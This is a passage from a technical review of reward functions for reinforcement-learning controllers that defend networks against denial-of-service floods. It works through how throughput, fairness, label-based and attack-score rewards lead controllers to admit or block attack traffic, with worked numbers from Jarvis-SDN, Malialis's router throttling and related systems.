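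The reward in Iroko also subtracts the standard deviation of the allocations, to keep them fair and prevent starvation. Like the equal-share scheduler, this should help against a single attacker but not against many. With 60 attacking machines, dividing the server's capacity equally leaves each user about 0.13 Mbit/s, and the fairness term would penalise a controller that favoured the users.

Ruffy and colleagues did not test attacks, but one of their set-ups resembles a flood. Two machines each sent a constant 10 Mbit/s over a shared 10 Mbit/s link. Some runs used UDP, which left all congestion control to the learned policy. The fair solution was 5 Mbit/s each, which would have given an attacker using one of the machines half the link. All three learning algorithms earned more reward than TCP New Vegas, a conventional baseline, while keeping the queue short.

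Penalties can also make a controller restrict traffic too much. In a second test, on a larger network of 16 machines and 20 switches, the best-performing algorithm settled on a very low bandwidth. Ruffy and colleagues thought they needed longer training, more runs and more tuning before drawing conclusions. Still, a controller that avoids queues by letting little traffic through denies service to users even when there is no attacker.

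### A guaranteed minimum for each user

Jarvis-SDN's second term, F₂, is meant to stop some users from taking an unfair share of the bandwidth. As printed:

F₂ = the average over users of (1 − aᵢ) bᵢ, if SLA ≤ (1 − aᵢ) bᵢ for every user i

F₂ = −C₂ otherwise

SLA is the rate promised in the users' service level agreements, again drawn from a normal distribution, and C₂ is another large penalty. The controller has no list of attackers, so an attacker counts as a user with the same promised rate. If that rate is 0.5 Mbit/s, throttling the attacker's 6 Mbit/s flow by 90% leaves 0.6 Mbit/s and incurs no penalty. Blocking the flow completely sets F₂ to −C₂, just as cutting off a real customer would.

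Mudgerikar and colleagues gave F₁ and F₂ equal weights of 0.5. When every flow lies between the promised minimum and the threshold, the two terms are identical, and their weighted sum is the average number of bytes delivered. F₂ therefore adds a floor to F₁ but does not measure equality within that range. In the 8 Mbit/s example, with the attack score switched off and C₂ set at 10 for illustration, passing everything scores 2.25 and blocking the attacker scores about −4.6. An attack score would have to outweigh that difference for the controller to learn to block anyone.

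A distributed flood makes the promises impossible to keep, because honouring a minimum of 0.5 Mbit/s for 63 flows requires 31.5 Mbit/s, almost four times the server's capacity. With F₁ repaired to use the total, the controller must accept one penalty or the other. If C₁ and C₂ are equal, it earns more reward by passing the whole flood, because the byte count it collects from F₂ is larger than the one it would collect from F₁ after cutting the load to fit. The designer can prevent this by making C₁ sufficiently larger than C₂, but the paper requires only that both exceed the maximum throughput.

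The printed condition tests what the user actually sends, so someone who sends only 0.1 Mbit/s falls short of the minimum even if the controller drops nothing. That must happen often on a web server, since people who read pages download much more than they upload. If the condition applies to all users together, one user below the minimum sets F₂ to −C₂ whatever the controller does. F₂ then has no influence on the choice of action, and blocking the attacker adds no further penalty. Whether F₂ protects an attacker would therefore depend on how much an unrelated user is sending.

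The likely intention was to guarantee each user the promised rate or the rate they send, whichever is lower. Replacing SLA with min(SLA, bᵢ) would achieve that and remove the problem of quiet users, but the attacker would still be guaranteed the promised rate.

Other fairness rewards also don't identify which flows deserve a fair share. *PHaul* (2026), which describes an agent for forwarding traffic across a wireless network, uses the reward (1 + γ) × throughput + (1 − γ) × fairness, with both quantities rescaled as training proceeds. The parameter γ sets only the balance between throughput and fairness, and at γ = 1 the fairness term disappears.

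A more promising variation is to give no reward for bytes above the target. Sample code in Bista's textbook assigns a fixed reward when a class of traffic meets its targets for delay, throughput and loss, and a deduction when it falls short. Applying this to individual users would remove the incentive to admit a large flood from one source, since the attacker's extra traffic would add no reward and could push other users below their targets. The controller would hold the attacker near the target rate, but it would still lose reward by blocking the attacker completely. It would also treat a flood made of many modest flows as many separate users whose targets it should meet.

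### Throughput minus delay, loss and variability

Another family of rewards subtracts the symptoms of congestion. Many of these belong to programs that run on the sender's machine and control only its own rate. Abedini, Jalaly Bidgoly and Nickray (2025), in *A Novel Reinforcement Learning-based Congestion Control Algorithm for DDoS-Induced Adversarial Conditions*, designed one for blockchain networks, in which many machines, or nodes, exchange transactions without a central server. Each node learns by Q-learning when to enlarge or shrink its TCP window. Its reward is:

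R = ηT − βD − λP − µV

T is throughput, D is delay, P is the packet loss rate and V is the variability of the congestion signals over a recent period. The four Greek letters are adjustable weights.

When loss or delay rises, the node treats it as a possible sign of an attack and immediately shrinks its window, which reduces the load on the network. Abedini and colleagues say that the method doesn't distinguish legitimate flows from malicious ones and shouldn't be regarded as a filter. It can reduce traffic only from the nodes that run it.

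V is meant to handle attacks that arrive in short pulses. Abedini and colleagues write that including it penalises variable congestion less than sustained congestion, but the minus sign has the opposite effect. If µ is positive and two periods have the same average throughput, delay and loss, the more variable one has the larger V and so the lower reward. Either the sign or the explanation is probably wrong.

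#### Do honest senders give way to the flood?

If honest nodes shrink their windows and the attackers don't, the attackers should gain capacity. This is an inference from the design, since Abedini and colleagues didn't measure it. Plain TCP senders also shrink their windows, so the question is whether training reduces the problem or worsens it.

The answer depends on the weights, and the paper doesn't give them. Another system provides a set to try. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained a sender called Aurora with this reward:

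R = 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

Throughput is in packets per second, latency is in seconds, and loss is the fraction of sent packets that go unacknowledged. Suppose a flood equal to 160% of a link's capacity shares the link with one honest sender, which cuts its sending rate from 40% of capacity to 10%. The loss rate falls from 50% to 41%, which adds about 176 points to the sender's reward. Latency hardly changes, because the flood alone keeps the queue full. The sender's throughput drops from 20% of capacity to about 6%.

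On a link that carries 100 packets per second, that drop lowers the reward by 141 points, and the sender scores higher by backing off. On a link that carries 500, it lowers the reward by 706 points, and the sender scores higher if it doesn't back off. These are the slowest and fastest links in Aurora's training, so the same formula can favour different behaviour on different networks. The papers on other systems describe a similar sensitivity. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based TCP Congestion Control Algorithm* (2025), which also sets throughput against latency, the weight on latency was a critical setting in training. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing* cautions that one metric can dominate a weighted reward when network conditions change, and a flood changes them drastically.

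A learned sender might also detect when slowing down would not reduce loss. Jay and colleagues found that Aurora could distinguish random packet loss, which doesn't depend on the sender's rate, from loss that rises with it. In tests with up to 8% random loss, Aurora kept its throughput near the link's capacity at loss rates where CUBIC and one other algorithm could not. Most of the loss during a severe flood is also beyond an honest sender's control, so an Aurora-like sender might slow down less than TCP does. However, Aurora's training included at most 5% random loss and no competing traffic, so this may not hold in a real flood.

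A persistent sender can harm other honest users, because they may be the ones that give way. Jay and colleagues warn that an agent trained alongside TCP might learn to cause occasional packet loss to make TCP back off and free up capacity. A legitimate program would then be deliberately forcing other senders to slow down, as a flood does. No reward given to the honest sender can slow an attacker. In *Congestion Control Principles*, Floyd (2000) repeated an earlier recommendation that engineers continue to develop router mechanisms for flows that don't respond to congestion.

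#### The simulation results

Abedini and colleagues simulated ten legitimate nodes and two attackers on a network with a default bandwidth of 100 Mbit/s, round-trip times of 50 to 150 milliseconds and queues of 500 packets. TCP made up 80% of the flows and UDP the rest. The attacks had three levels: 5,000 packets per second for 10 seconds, 10,000 for 20 seconds and 20,000 for 30 seconds. The team ran each scenario 100 times and compared their method with several classic versions of TCP, the queue-management scheme RED and three recent methods based on reinforcement learning.

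The paper reports that its method had the highest throughput, bandwidth utilisation and stability, and the lowest delay and packet loss, at every attack level. It presents the results in charts, without a table of figures, and measures performance across the whole network rather than for individual flows. It does not state whether the totals include the attackers' packets. If they do, higher throughput during an attack could mean that legitimate nodes got better service or that more of the flood got through.

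The size of the attacks is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't state the packet length. At 1,500 bytes per packet, the middle attack level would come to 120 Mbit/s and fill the link by itself, so we could learn almost nothing about the users from high utilisation. At 64 bytes, even the strongest attack would take up only about a tenth of the link. The results are consistent with a method that handles congestion well, but to find out whether the ten legitimate nodes kept their share, someone would have to repeat the simulation and count their traffic separately.

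#### The same terms in a central controller

A central controller with this kind of reward has different incentives, because it can throttle the attacker as well as the users. *Photonic spiking reinforcement learning for intelligent routing* (2026) combines these terms centrally, rewarding a software-defined network's routing agent for throughput and load balance and penalising it for packet loss and other costs. That agent selects paths, but the designers of a controller that drops packets would have to decide whether deliberate drops count as loss.

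If deliberate drops count as losses, a loss term discourages blocking an attack. In the 8 Mbit/s example, blocking the flood loses 67% of all packets (assuming equal packet sizes), compared with 13% for trimming the flood and 11% for cutting the users instead. The loss term ranks the three options in the same order as throughput does, so adding it strengthens the preference for cutting the users. If deliberate drops don't count, the controller can improve its figures by refusing traffic, and Bista lists reducing loss "by rejecting difficult traffic" among the ways an agent can game a network reward. A delay term is less troublesome. It rewards the controller for keeping queues short, whether it does so by dropping the attacker's packets or the users'.

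### How the rewards compare

The entries in this table are predictions from the formulas, not measurements, and they assume that the controller learns to score as highly as it can.

| Reward | Flood from one source | Flood from many sources | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total throughput | Admits most or all of it, sometimes at users' expense | The same | Which bytes are legitimate, and how much load the server can take |
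| Throughput with a limit on each flow (F₁ as printed) | Holds the flood below the threshold, but the total can still overload the server | Admits everything without a penalty | Total load, and which flows are legitimate |
| Throughput with a limit on total load (F₁ repaired) | Prevents overload, but may fill the server with attack traffic | Prevents overload, but leaves users a small share | Which flows are legitimate |
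| Guaranteed minimum per user (F₂ as printed) | Usually penalises blocking the attacker, and pays for bytes above the minimum | The minimums alone can exceed the server's capacity | Who is entitled to the minimum, and how much each user wanted to send |
| Utilisation minus queues and unequal allocations (Ruffy and colleagues) | Holds the attacker to roughly an equal share | Attackers' equal shares crowd out the users | Which machines belong to an attacker |
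| Throughput minus delay, loss and variability, at the sender (Abedini and colleagues) | Honest senders may give way, depending on the weights | The same | Whether an attack is causing the congestion |
| Throughput minus delay and loss, at a central controller | Keeps queues short, but discourages blocking if deliberate drops count as loss | The same | Whose packets were dropped, and why |

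## Rewards that count only legitimate traffic

The most direct repair to a throughput reward is to leave the attacker's bytes out of it. Malialis and Kudenko (2013), in *Multiagent Router Throttling*, proposed a reward of this kind eight years before Mudgerikar and colleagues described the failure. Malialis (2014), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Network Intrusion Response*, a doctoral thesis that develops the idea, gives the exact form:

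r = −1, if the load on the server exceeds its limit

r = legitimate traffic that reaches the server ÷ all legitimate traffic sent to it, otherwise

In the 8 Mbit/s example, the throughput reward gave its top score to passing the whole flood and cutting off one user, which fills the server exactly. That action now scores 0.67, while trimming the flood by 20% or blocking it entirely scores 1. Passing all 9 Mbit/s overloads the server and scores −1.

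Trimming and blocking earn the same reward because, under this formula, attack traffic doesn't affect the reward until the server is full. The controller may therefore let in as much of the flood as the server has room for. The penalty for overload discourages it from running too close to the limit. If serving every user carries a probability q of overload, the average reward is (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. A cautious policy that serves 80% of user traffic and never overloads the server earns 0.8, which is more whenever q is above 10%.

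If the denominator is what TCP users currently send, the reward can hide a drop in their service, as with rewards for satisfied demand. In Malialis's example of learning on a live network, the denominator is instead the legitimate traffic that the server usually received before the attack. This removes the problem, but a quiet hour would then look like lost traffic.

### Routers that learn to throttle

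Malialis and Kudenko gave this reward to learning programs, or agents, on several routers upstream of the server. Every two seconds, each agent measures only how much traffic for the server has arrived at its router, then chooses what fraction to drop from ten options between 0 and 90%. Malialis and Kudenko did not let agents drop everything, because a router's traffic probably includes some real users, and cutting them off is what the attacker wants. The agents all receive the same reward and do not communicate.

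The simulated network had six hosts, three routers with agents and a server limited to 8 Mbit/s. At the start of each one-minute training episode, the simulator made each host an attacker with probability 0.4 and a legitimate user otherwise. Each user sent up to 1 Mbit/s and each attacker sent between 2.5 and 6 Mbit/s, at constant rates over UDP. Training lasted 62,500 episodes, or about 43 days of simulated traffic, and the agents tried random actions during the first 50,000.

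The discount factor was zero, so the agents learned only which drop rate gives the best immediate reward at each load. Malialis justifies this by arguing that attacks start, stop and change for reasons unrelated to the agents' last action. That is reasonable for constant-rate UDP, but it would be harder to defend for TCP users, whose next few seconds of traffic depend on what the router has just dropped.

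Malialis and Kudenko tested the policies from 20 separate trainings on six attack patterns, using 50 newly drawn episodes. They compared the agents with two non-learning forms of Router Throttling, in which the server sets how much traffic upstream routers hold back. The simpler form makes every router drop the same fraction of its traffic, while the stronger one gives every router the same rate cap.

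The agents delivered significantly more legitimate traffic than the equal-fraction method in all six patterns. Their advantage over the rate cap depended on how quickly the attack changed. They did not differ significantly from the rate cap against a constant attack, a gradually increasing one or long pulses, but they did better against medium and short pulses and against a mixture of constant and pulsing attackers. The rate cap reaches its level through repeated adjustment, whereas a trained agent sets a drop rate directly from a load reading. When the pulses repeated every two seconds, matching the measurement interval, the rate cap did worse than even the equal-fraction method.

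In a smaller network with two agents, Malialis found that the rate cap did slightly better than the learning agents against the gradually increasing attack. The results therefore support learning mainly for rapidly changing attacks. Neither set of experiments included agents trained on total throughput, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the reward.

### How much an agent can infer from load

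The agents use labels only in training. Afterwards, their only input is the load at their own router. This works because the slowest attacker in the simulation sent two and a half times as much traffic as the fastest user, so a heavy load almost always meant an attacker.

Malialis and Kudenko acknowledge that their design doesn't handle "meek" attackers, who send at the same rate as ordinary users. Malialis later tested this case with 102 agents, a lower server limit and everyone sending at most 1 Mbit/s. An improved version of the system served 69% of legitimate traffic, compared with 90% against aggressive attackers. It still beat the rate cap by 17 percentage points. Malialis proposes giving the agents information beyond traffic volume, since volume doesn't distinguish meek attackers from ordinary users.

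Even when attackers are aggressive, a router's load may not show how much traffic it should drop. Malialis describes two situations in which one router receives 7 Mbit/s from two users and an attacker. The best action is to drop 10% in the first situation, where another router also has an attacker behind it, and 30% in the second, where the other routers carry only users. A fixed set of drop rates that avoids overload in both situations delivers 2.7 of the users' 4 Mbit/s in the first, where the best possible figure is 2.9, and 3 of 5 Mbit/s in the second, where it is 4.4.

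That example overstates the loss somewhat. The other router receives 6 Mbit/s in the first situation and 2 in the second, so a policy that responds to load could drop much of the traffic in one and none in the other. It would reach 4.4 in the second situation and lose only 0.2 in the first.

#### Working out which agent helped

A shared reward becomes less informative as the number of agents grows, because each agent's contribution disappears among everyone else's. With 102 agents learning during an attack, the original design served only 46% of legitimate traffic, well below the rate cap's 76%. Malialis raised this to 90% by dividing the agents into teams and giving each one a "difference reward":

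Dᵢ = reward with agent i's action − reward if agent i had dropped nothing

Malialis illustrates the calculation with three routers, A, B and C, in front of a server that can take 8 Mbit/s. Each user sends 1 Mbit/s and each attacker sends 5. Two users and an attacker are behind A, one user is behind B, and one user and an attacker are behind C. If A drops 90% of its traffic and the others drop half, the server receives 4.2 Mbit/s. Users sent 4 Mbit/s in total and 1.2 of that reaches the server, so the shared reward is 1.2/4, or 0.3.

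- Had A dropped nothing, the server would have received 10.5 Mbit/s. This version of the reward makes the penalty grow with the overload, and here it would be about −0.66. A's difference reward is therefore 0.3 + 0.66, or 0.96.
- Had C dropped nothing, the load would have been 7.2, which the server can handle, and user traffic would have risen to 1.7. C's difference reward is 0.3 − 0.425, or about −0.13.

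C thus learns to stop dropping, although five sixths of its traffic comes from an attacker. This is correct under this reward, because C can't drop attack traffic without also dropping its user's, and the server has room for both.

### Deciding for each sender separately

An agent that drops the same fraction of all traffic at its router harms legitimate users who share that router with an attacker. In 2019, Simpson, Rogers and Pezaros instead had their agents decide separately for each traffic source. They kept the same basic reward (the share of legitimate traffic served, with a penalty for overload), so a perfect score is still 1.

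The experiments used two kinds of agent. An Instant agent sets a sender's drop rate directly, while a Guarded agent can only raise or lower it one step at a time. This limits the damage one bad decision can do to a real user, but the agent takes longer to restrict an attacker.

With 16 hosts behind each agent and users on TCP, Guarded agents that shared their learning earned an average reward of 0.708, compared with 0.320 for Malialis and Kudenko's method. Deciding separately for each sender therefore helped a great deal in this setting, where many users would have shared a router with an attacker under the earlier method.

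SPIFFY, a defence that uses no learning, did better still, scoring 0.999 on TCP traffic. It briefly gives senders more bandwidth and checks which of them speed up. TCP users slowed by congestion will speed up, while bots already sending as fast as they can will not.

The result reversed for voice traffic, where SPIFFY scored 0.053 and the shared Guarded agents scored 0.504. A call needs a roughly constant rate and does not usually speed up when more bandwidth becomes available, so SPIFFY's test gives it the same result as a bot. The agents' score would still leave many calls unusable, but it is far better than blocking nearly all of them.

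The better defence depends on the mix of traffic. If scores on a mixed network were a weighted average of these figures, SPIFFY would score higher once TCP made up more than about 61% of the traffic. An operator could also use both, testing TCP senders with SPIFFY and using the learned agents for the rest.

### Who decides which traffic is legitimate?

Each of these learned controllers needs labels showing how much of the traffic is legitimate, at least during training. These are easy to get in a simulation, because the experimenter created the users and the attackers. Malialis and Kudenko recommend training in simulation or on an isolated test network, then deploying the finished policy without labels.

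The policy then depends on how well the simulation matches the real network, and Malialis and Kudenko concede that attackers' behaviour is very difficult to model. The operator also has to repeat the training in advance for each server it wants to protect, and again if the network changes.

Recorded attacks are another source of labels. In *In-network Reinforcement Learning for Attack Mitigation using Programmable Data Plane in SDN*, Ganesan and Sarac trained an agent to write packet-filtering rules for switches. They replayed two public datasets in which every flow is labelled, and they call the reward based on those labels an "oracle reward". They assume that reliable feedback exists and leave a practical way of obtaining it to future work. Apostu and colleagues' warning about detectors that overfit such datasets applies here too, since the agent learns to recognise attacks as the dataset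 labels them. More recent work has the same difficulty, as QoSentry, the 2025 controller, was also tested with emulated users.

#### Estimating legitimate traffic during an attack

Malialis suggests several ways for a server to estimate its legitimate traffic during an attack. It can compare current behaviour with the habits of its regular customers, treat traffic that first appeared after the attack began as suspect, or check whether it has seen an address before. An earlier study of the 2001 CodeRed worm found that only 0.6% to 14% of the addresses in the attack had previously contacted the site.

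Address history has weaknesses, several of which Malialis describes. An attacker who knows about the check can have the bots visit the site beforehand. A regular customer's computer may since have become part of a botnet. New customers, and those who have not visited for a while, would count as attackers. Attackers can also forge addresses.

A server may be able to reward a controller for letting legitimate traffic through even if it can't identify that traffic well enough to drop everything else. A filter needs a verdict on each packet, while the reward needs only an estimate of how much legitimate traffic got through. An online shop, for example, might estimate this from the number of completed orders, which come far too late to help it filter the packets involved. Malialis accepts that filtering is enough when a detector can describe the attack precisely, and proposes learning for cases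 where the detector can't.

But late information is also harder to learn from. In Malialis's design, an agent acts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, and an order may take several minutes. By the time the order arrives, the agent has changed its drop rate thousands of times and has no simple way to tell which changes helped.

Speed matters if the controller learns during the attack. With 102 agents, Malialis's best version needed about 200 steps to match the rate cap and about 2,000 to reach its own best performance, which Malialis estimates would take three to seven minutes on a real network. By Cloudflare's count, most network-layer attacks end within ten minutes. Starting from a policy trained in simulation helps considerably. In a test with 30 agents, a controller that did so performed about as well as the rate cap at the start and then improved.

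#### Test flows and reports from other networks

An operator can avoid guessing which traffic is legitimate by sending test traffic to the server and measuring how much arrives. If the router drops the same fraction of everything, this gives a good estimate of how much legitimate traffic gets through, because the test packets suffer the same losses as the users' packets beside them. But a controller that treats each sender separately can earn a high reward by learning to recognise the test senders and serving only those. To prevent this, the operator would have to make the test senders resemble real users in how much they send and when they appear, and change their addresses regularly.

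Other networks can also supply estimates of legitimate traffic. Malialis's teams of routers may belong to different companies, and each team's leader sends its agents an estimate of the legitimate traffic passing through. A network close to the senders may know its customers better than the distant server does. Malialis notes that these messages need authentication, but that only confirms who sent them. A provider might still mistakenly report traffic from infected customers as legitimate.

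### Measuring service instead of labelling traffic

A reward doesn't need labels if it measures something that happens to legitimate users but not to attackers. *AutoDefense* (Mi, Mohaisen and Wang) uses retransmissions. A TCP sender resends lost packets, whereas a flood from forged addresses only sends new ones. In the paper's test network, an attack combined with a blanket rate limit raised legitimate users' retransmissions from 181 packets per second to about 538.

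The reward subtracts these signs of trouble from a small allowance:

r = min(0.03 − (retransmitted packets + out-of-order packets) ÷ active flows, 0)

The controller gets the best possible score, 0, when there are no more than 0.03 such packets per active flow. When an attack begins, the switch puts all traffic under one rate limit and samples the packets that the limit discards. The system groups these packets by source and destination address. The learning agent adjusts two thresholds, not drop rates, and these determine which groups look legitimate enough to be exempted from the limit. Larger and denser groups qualify, on the theory that attack traffic comes from scattered sources that each send only briefly.

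Mi and colleagues report that AutoDefense cut attack traffic by 39% and let 48.6% more legitimate flows into the network. Completion time for each user's slow downloads (the 95th percentile) improved by 42.7%. During an attack that imitated visitors to the 1998 World Cup website, legitimate traffic stayed near the full 10 gigabits per second with the defence and fell by about half without it. The tests used only one switch and three machines, so they are encouraging evidence that the mechanism works but a weaker guide to how it would perform on a large network.

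The reward's denominator is a weak point. Mi and colleagues divide by the number of active flows so that the agent doesn't earn a good score when an attack has starved legitimate traffic, a situation they describe as having few signals and many active flows. But a large number of active flows makes the penalty smaller. With 10 retransmissions and 1,000 active flows, the ratio is 0.01 and the agent gets the best possible score, even if the users have given up. The division works as intended only if starved flows soon stop counting as active. Attack flows that the monitor mistakes for active ones would also lower the ratio.

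Mi and colleagues state that the reward also covers only legitimate users on TCP. An ordinary voice call over UDP doesn't produce the retransmissions that the reward counts, so the reward wouldn't fall if the agent left calls under the rate limit. SPIFFY also recognises users by how their TCP traffic behaves, so it fails on voice traffic too.

### When the labels are wrong

The damage from a wrong label depends on which traffic it affects. Suppose that 5% of the bytes in every flow in the 8 Mbit/s example are mislabelled, in both directions. Passing the whole flood then scores 0.70, trimming it 0.98 and blocking it 0.90. The controller still gives users' traffic priority, but trimming and blocking no longer tie, because the part of the flood labelled legitimate now earns reward.

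If the attacker's entire flow is instead mislabelled as legitimate, the formula measures the share of total demand, including the attacker's, that is met. The controller then again has an incentive to cut users' traffic in favour of the flood.

In a distributed flood, a low error rate can do the same damage if the attack is large enough. Suppose the labels are wrong for 5% of attacking machines and each machine sends 1 Mbit/s:

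- With 60 machines, three count as legitimate. Together with the three real users they send 6 Mbit/s, so the server has room for all of them.
- With 1,000 machines, 50 count as legitimate. They and the users send 53 Mbit/s, and a controller that fills the server with any 8 of these has the highest possible score. If it chose at random, about 15% of the users' traffic would get through.

An operator therefore can't judge a labelling method by its error rate alone. The system coped well when Malialis tested it with random errors, but those errors were in the routers' load readings, not in the labels.

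#### Putting a price on each mistake

Some designs score the controller's mistakes directly. Feng, Li and Nguyen, in *Application-Layer DDoS Defense with Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that judges individual requests to a server. Labelling is particularly hard here because a hostile request can be identical to a legitimate one except for its context. The agent uses twelve measurements, including the sender's recent behaviour, how much work the request is likely to take to answer, and how busy the server is. It can accept or postpone the request, drop it (alone or with all similar ones), or have a router block the sender's address or the whole range around it.

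While the server is below 75% load, the agent scores 0 for accepting a legitimate request and loses 2 points for rejecting one. It gains 1 point for stopping a hostile request and loses 1 for letting one in. Above 75%, the points for hostile requests grow with load and the penalty for rejecting legitimate ones shrinks. Because the agent earns points for stopping an attack, blocking the attack scores higher than trimming it, even when the server has spare capacity.

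If later effects are ignored, these numbers determine how sure the agent must be that a request is hostile before rejecting it. When a request is hostile with probability p, rejecting it at low load earns p − 2(1 − p) on average and accepting it earns −p, so rejection is better when p is above 50%. At full load, with the settings that Feng and colleagues used, the points for hostile requests are 2.37 times larger and the penalty for a wrong rejection falls from 2 to 0.84, so rejection is better when p is above about 15%.

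The results match this shift. When the server was lightly loaded, the agent rejected almost no legitimate requests. At full load it stopped 98.7% of hostile requests and rejected 17.6% of legitimate ones. Users as a group can still be better off with the agent. Without protection, the server started refusing more than 20% of legitimate requests when total traffic, hostile and legitimate combined, reached about 140 requests per second. The agent raised that threshold to 440.

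Feng and colleagues calculated the reward from the true labels of simulated traffic. The low threshold at full load would make the agent sensitive to errors in those labels. For example, if the labels marked one in five harmless large image downloads as hostile, p for these downloads would appear to be 20%. The agent would still accept them at low load, but it would learn to reject them all at full load.

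## Adding an attack score to the reward: Jarvis-SDN

Jarvis-SDN keeps the throughput reward and adds a second term that scores how hostile each flow looks. The score comes from a separate network that Mudgerikar and colleagues trained beforehand on recorded attacks, so the controller needs no labels while it runs. The score changes the reward the controller receives for letting a flow through, but does not block the flow directly. The designer sets the score's weight in the reward.

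### Training the attack score

The scoring network works in the same loop as the rate controller, with the same four traffic counts each second, eleven drop levels and one-minute episodes.

Standard attack detectors don't work well with a controller that acts every second. Most learn from datasets that describe whole flows, including their total size and duration, which the controller doesn't have until a flow ends. Mudgerikar and colleagues therefore trained theirs on one-second pieces of flows, which they call "partial attack signatures".

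Later evidence supports that choice. In *Early-Stage Anomaly Detection*, Pekar and Jozsa (2024) trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, on denial-of-service recordings from the same dataset. When they trained it on complete flows and tested it on unfinished ones, precision and recall fell by up to 30%. When they used unfinished flows for both, performance mostly held up. Reliable detection required at least about seven packets. A bot sending 0.1 Mbit/s in full-size packets sends about eight per second, so one second of its traffic is only just enough.

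The scoring network has its own reward. With b for the bytes that the user sends to the server in one second, and a for the fraction dropped, it is:

R = β (1 − a) b, in a benign episode

R = −µ (1 − a) b, in a malicious episode

The weights β and µ lie between 0 and 1. If both are 1, letting through 100 kilobytes of a user's traffic earns 100 points, letting through the same amount of attack traffic loses 100, and blocking either earns nothing.

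Mudgerikar and colleagues swap the terms "false positive" and "false negative" when they describe these weights. µ penalises attack traffic that gets through, which security researchers normally call a false negative, or Type 2 error. β rewards serving users, so it guards against false positives, or Type 1 errors. The paper gets the type numbers right but describes µ as the weight on false positives. Its results then use "false positive rate" in the usual sense, for benign episodes that the system classifies as malicious. An engineer who followed the description to reduce false alarms would raise µ, which produces more of them. The paper doesn't give the values it used for β and µ.

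Both rewards are proportional to bytes, so they depend most on whether the network judges large flows correctly. This works for floods, but it does little to train the network to recognise a low-volume attack such as SlowLoris. The rewards also give too little weight to people reading web pages. Their requests are small, so dropping one barely changes the reward, even though the person gets no page.

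Mudgerikar and colleagues trained the controller by replaying 20,177 malicious and 126,714 benign episodes from CICIDS, a public dataset of simulated attacks and ordinary traffic. Recorded traffic doesn't change when the controller drops packets, so they wrote a function by hand to adjust the counts after each drop. Whatever the controller learned about how senders respond to throttling depends on that function.

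### How well the score recognises attacks

Mudgerikar and colleagues compared their Q-network with three ordinary classifiers that label each second as benign or malicious. To test unseen attacks, they left three attacks out of training: SlowLoris, SlowHTTPTest and FTP-Patator, a tool for guessing passwords. In the table below, the first three columns of figures give accuracy per second. The last two give results per episode, on unseen attacks with noise added to the counts.

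| Method | Known attacks | With noise, low to high | Unseen attacks | Malicious episodes detected | Benign episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 99.92% | 70.58% to 26.60% | 53.22% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Random forest | 99.93% | 80.14% to 24.83% | 53.40% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Deep neural network | 97.22% | 95.56% to 80.24% | 70.28% | 100% | 72.8% |
| Q-network | 88.27% | 79.53% to 71.21% | 59.48% | 94% | 42.4% |

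The Q-network has the lowest accuracy on known attacks. Benign episodes made up 86% of the training data, so if the test data had the same mix, a detector that called everything benign would score only about two points lower than the Q-network. The deep neural network also beats the Q-network on noisy data and on unseen attacks when they are scored second by second. The evidence for the Q-network is in the last two columns, where it catches nearly as many malicious episodes as the deep neural network with far fewer false alarms.

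In those two columns, a single suspicious second marks the whole minute as malicious. If errors were independent, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 7.7% per second would flag about 99% of benign minutes, and one with a rate of 0.9% would flag about 42%. The trees' near-total failure could therefore come from a moderate error rate that the rule magnifies. Requiring several suspicious seconds would reduce false alarms for every method and might change the ranking, but Mudgerikar and colleagues don't report such a test. They attribute the Q-network's advantage to its training on cumulative reward over an episode and to how its reward penalises errors.

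The test was probably small. All the percentages for episodes, including the overall accuracies in the paper, fit a test set of 100 malicious and 125 benign episodes. If so, the Q-network's 42.4% false-alarm rate means it flagged 53 of the 125 benign episodes, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Even with the better figure, most alarms would be false on a network where attacks are rare. If one episode in a hundred were malicious, only about 2% of the episodes that the Q-network flagged would be real attacks. The effect on users would depend on how severely the controller throttled the other 98%.

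None of the three unseen attacks is a high-volume flood, so the 94% detection rate does not measure how well the score would detect a new kind of flood, the danger that motivated the system.

A later experiment, in Zaro's *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), comes closer to answering that question. It used a corrected version of the dataset, removed one family of attacks at a time from training, and set each detector to raise false alarms on 1% of benign flows. Averaged over six families, the detection rate ranged from 22.8% for the weaker of two neural networks to 76.2% for a random forest.

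Floods were easier to detect, but not for every method. All four detectors caught every distributed flood without having trained on one, plausibly because the training data included similar single-source attacks. When Zaro left single-source attacks out of the training data instead, the random forest still caught 98.8% of them, but the two neural networks caught only about 4% each. These detectors had 82 measurements of each complete flow, so the figures don't apply to detectors that get four counts per second. But the results suggest that tree methods are not inherently bad at detecting unfamiliar floods, and that the noise, the sparse data and the one-second rule may explain much of their failure in the Jarvis-SDN test.

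Mudgerikar and colleagues thought that unsupervised methods, which learn only what ordinary traffic looks like, might do better on unknown attacks. Zaro found that two such methods, at the same 1% false-alarm rate, caught less than 5% of single-source attacks and less than 1% of distributed floods. The strangest 1% of ordinary traffic is harmless but odd enough that a flood doesn't stand out from it.

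### What the security weight does

The rate controller is a second Q-network with this reward:

R = (1 − δ) F + δ D

F combines the throughput and fairness terms, F₁ and F₂. D is the average attack score over all flows, where each flow's score is the first network's Q-value for the drop level the controller has chosen. The security weight δ sets the balance between F and D.

A simplified version shows how δ affects a single flow. Suppose that F just counts bytes delivered, that D covers only the current second, and that β and µ are both 1. Let p be the probability that the flow is an attack. Each byte that the controller lets through then earns 1 − δ for throughput, plus δ times the expected attack score, which is (1 − p) − p:

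(1 − δ) + δ (1 − 2p) = 1 − 2pδ

The controller gains by passing the flow as long as this is positive, so it throttles the flow only if pδ is greater than ½.

| Security weight δ | Reward for a byte that is certainly hostile | Throttles a flow if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | never |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | never |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.625 |
| 0.99 | −0.98 | 0.505 |

At δ = 0.4, the controller is still rewarded for passing traffic even when the attack probability is 1. Raising δ lowers the threshold, but never below 0.5 with these values of β and µ. To make the controller throttle flows at lower probabilities, a designer would have to reduce β. At δ = 0.8, halving β lowers the threshold from 0.625 to 0.5.

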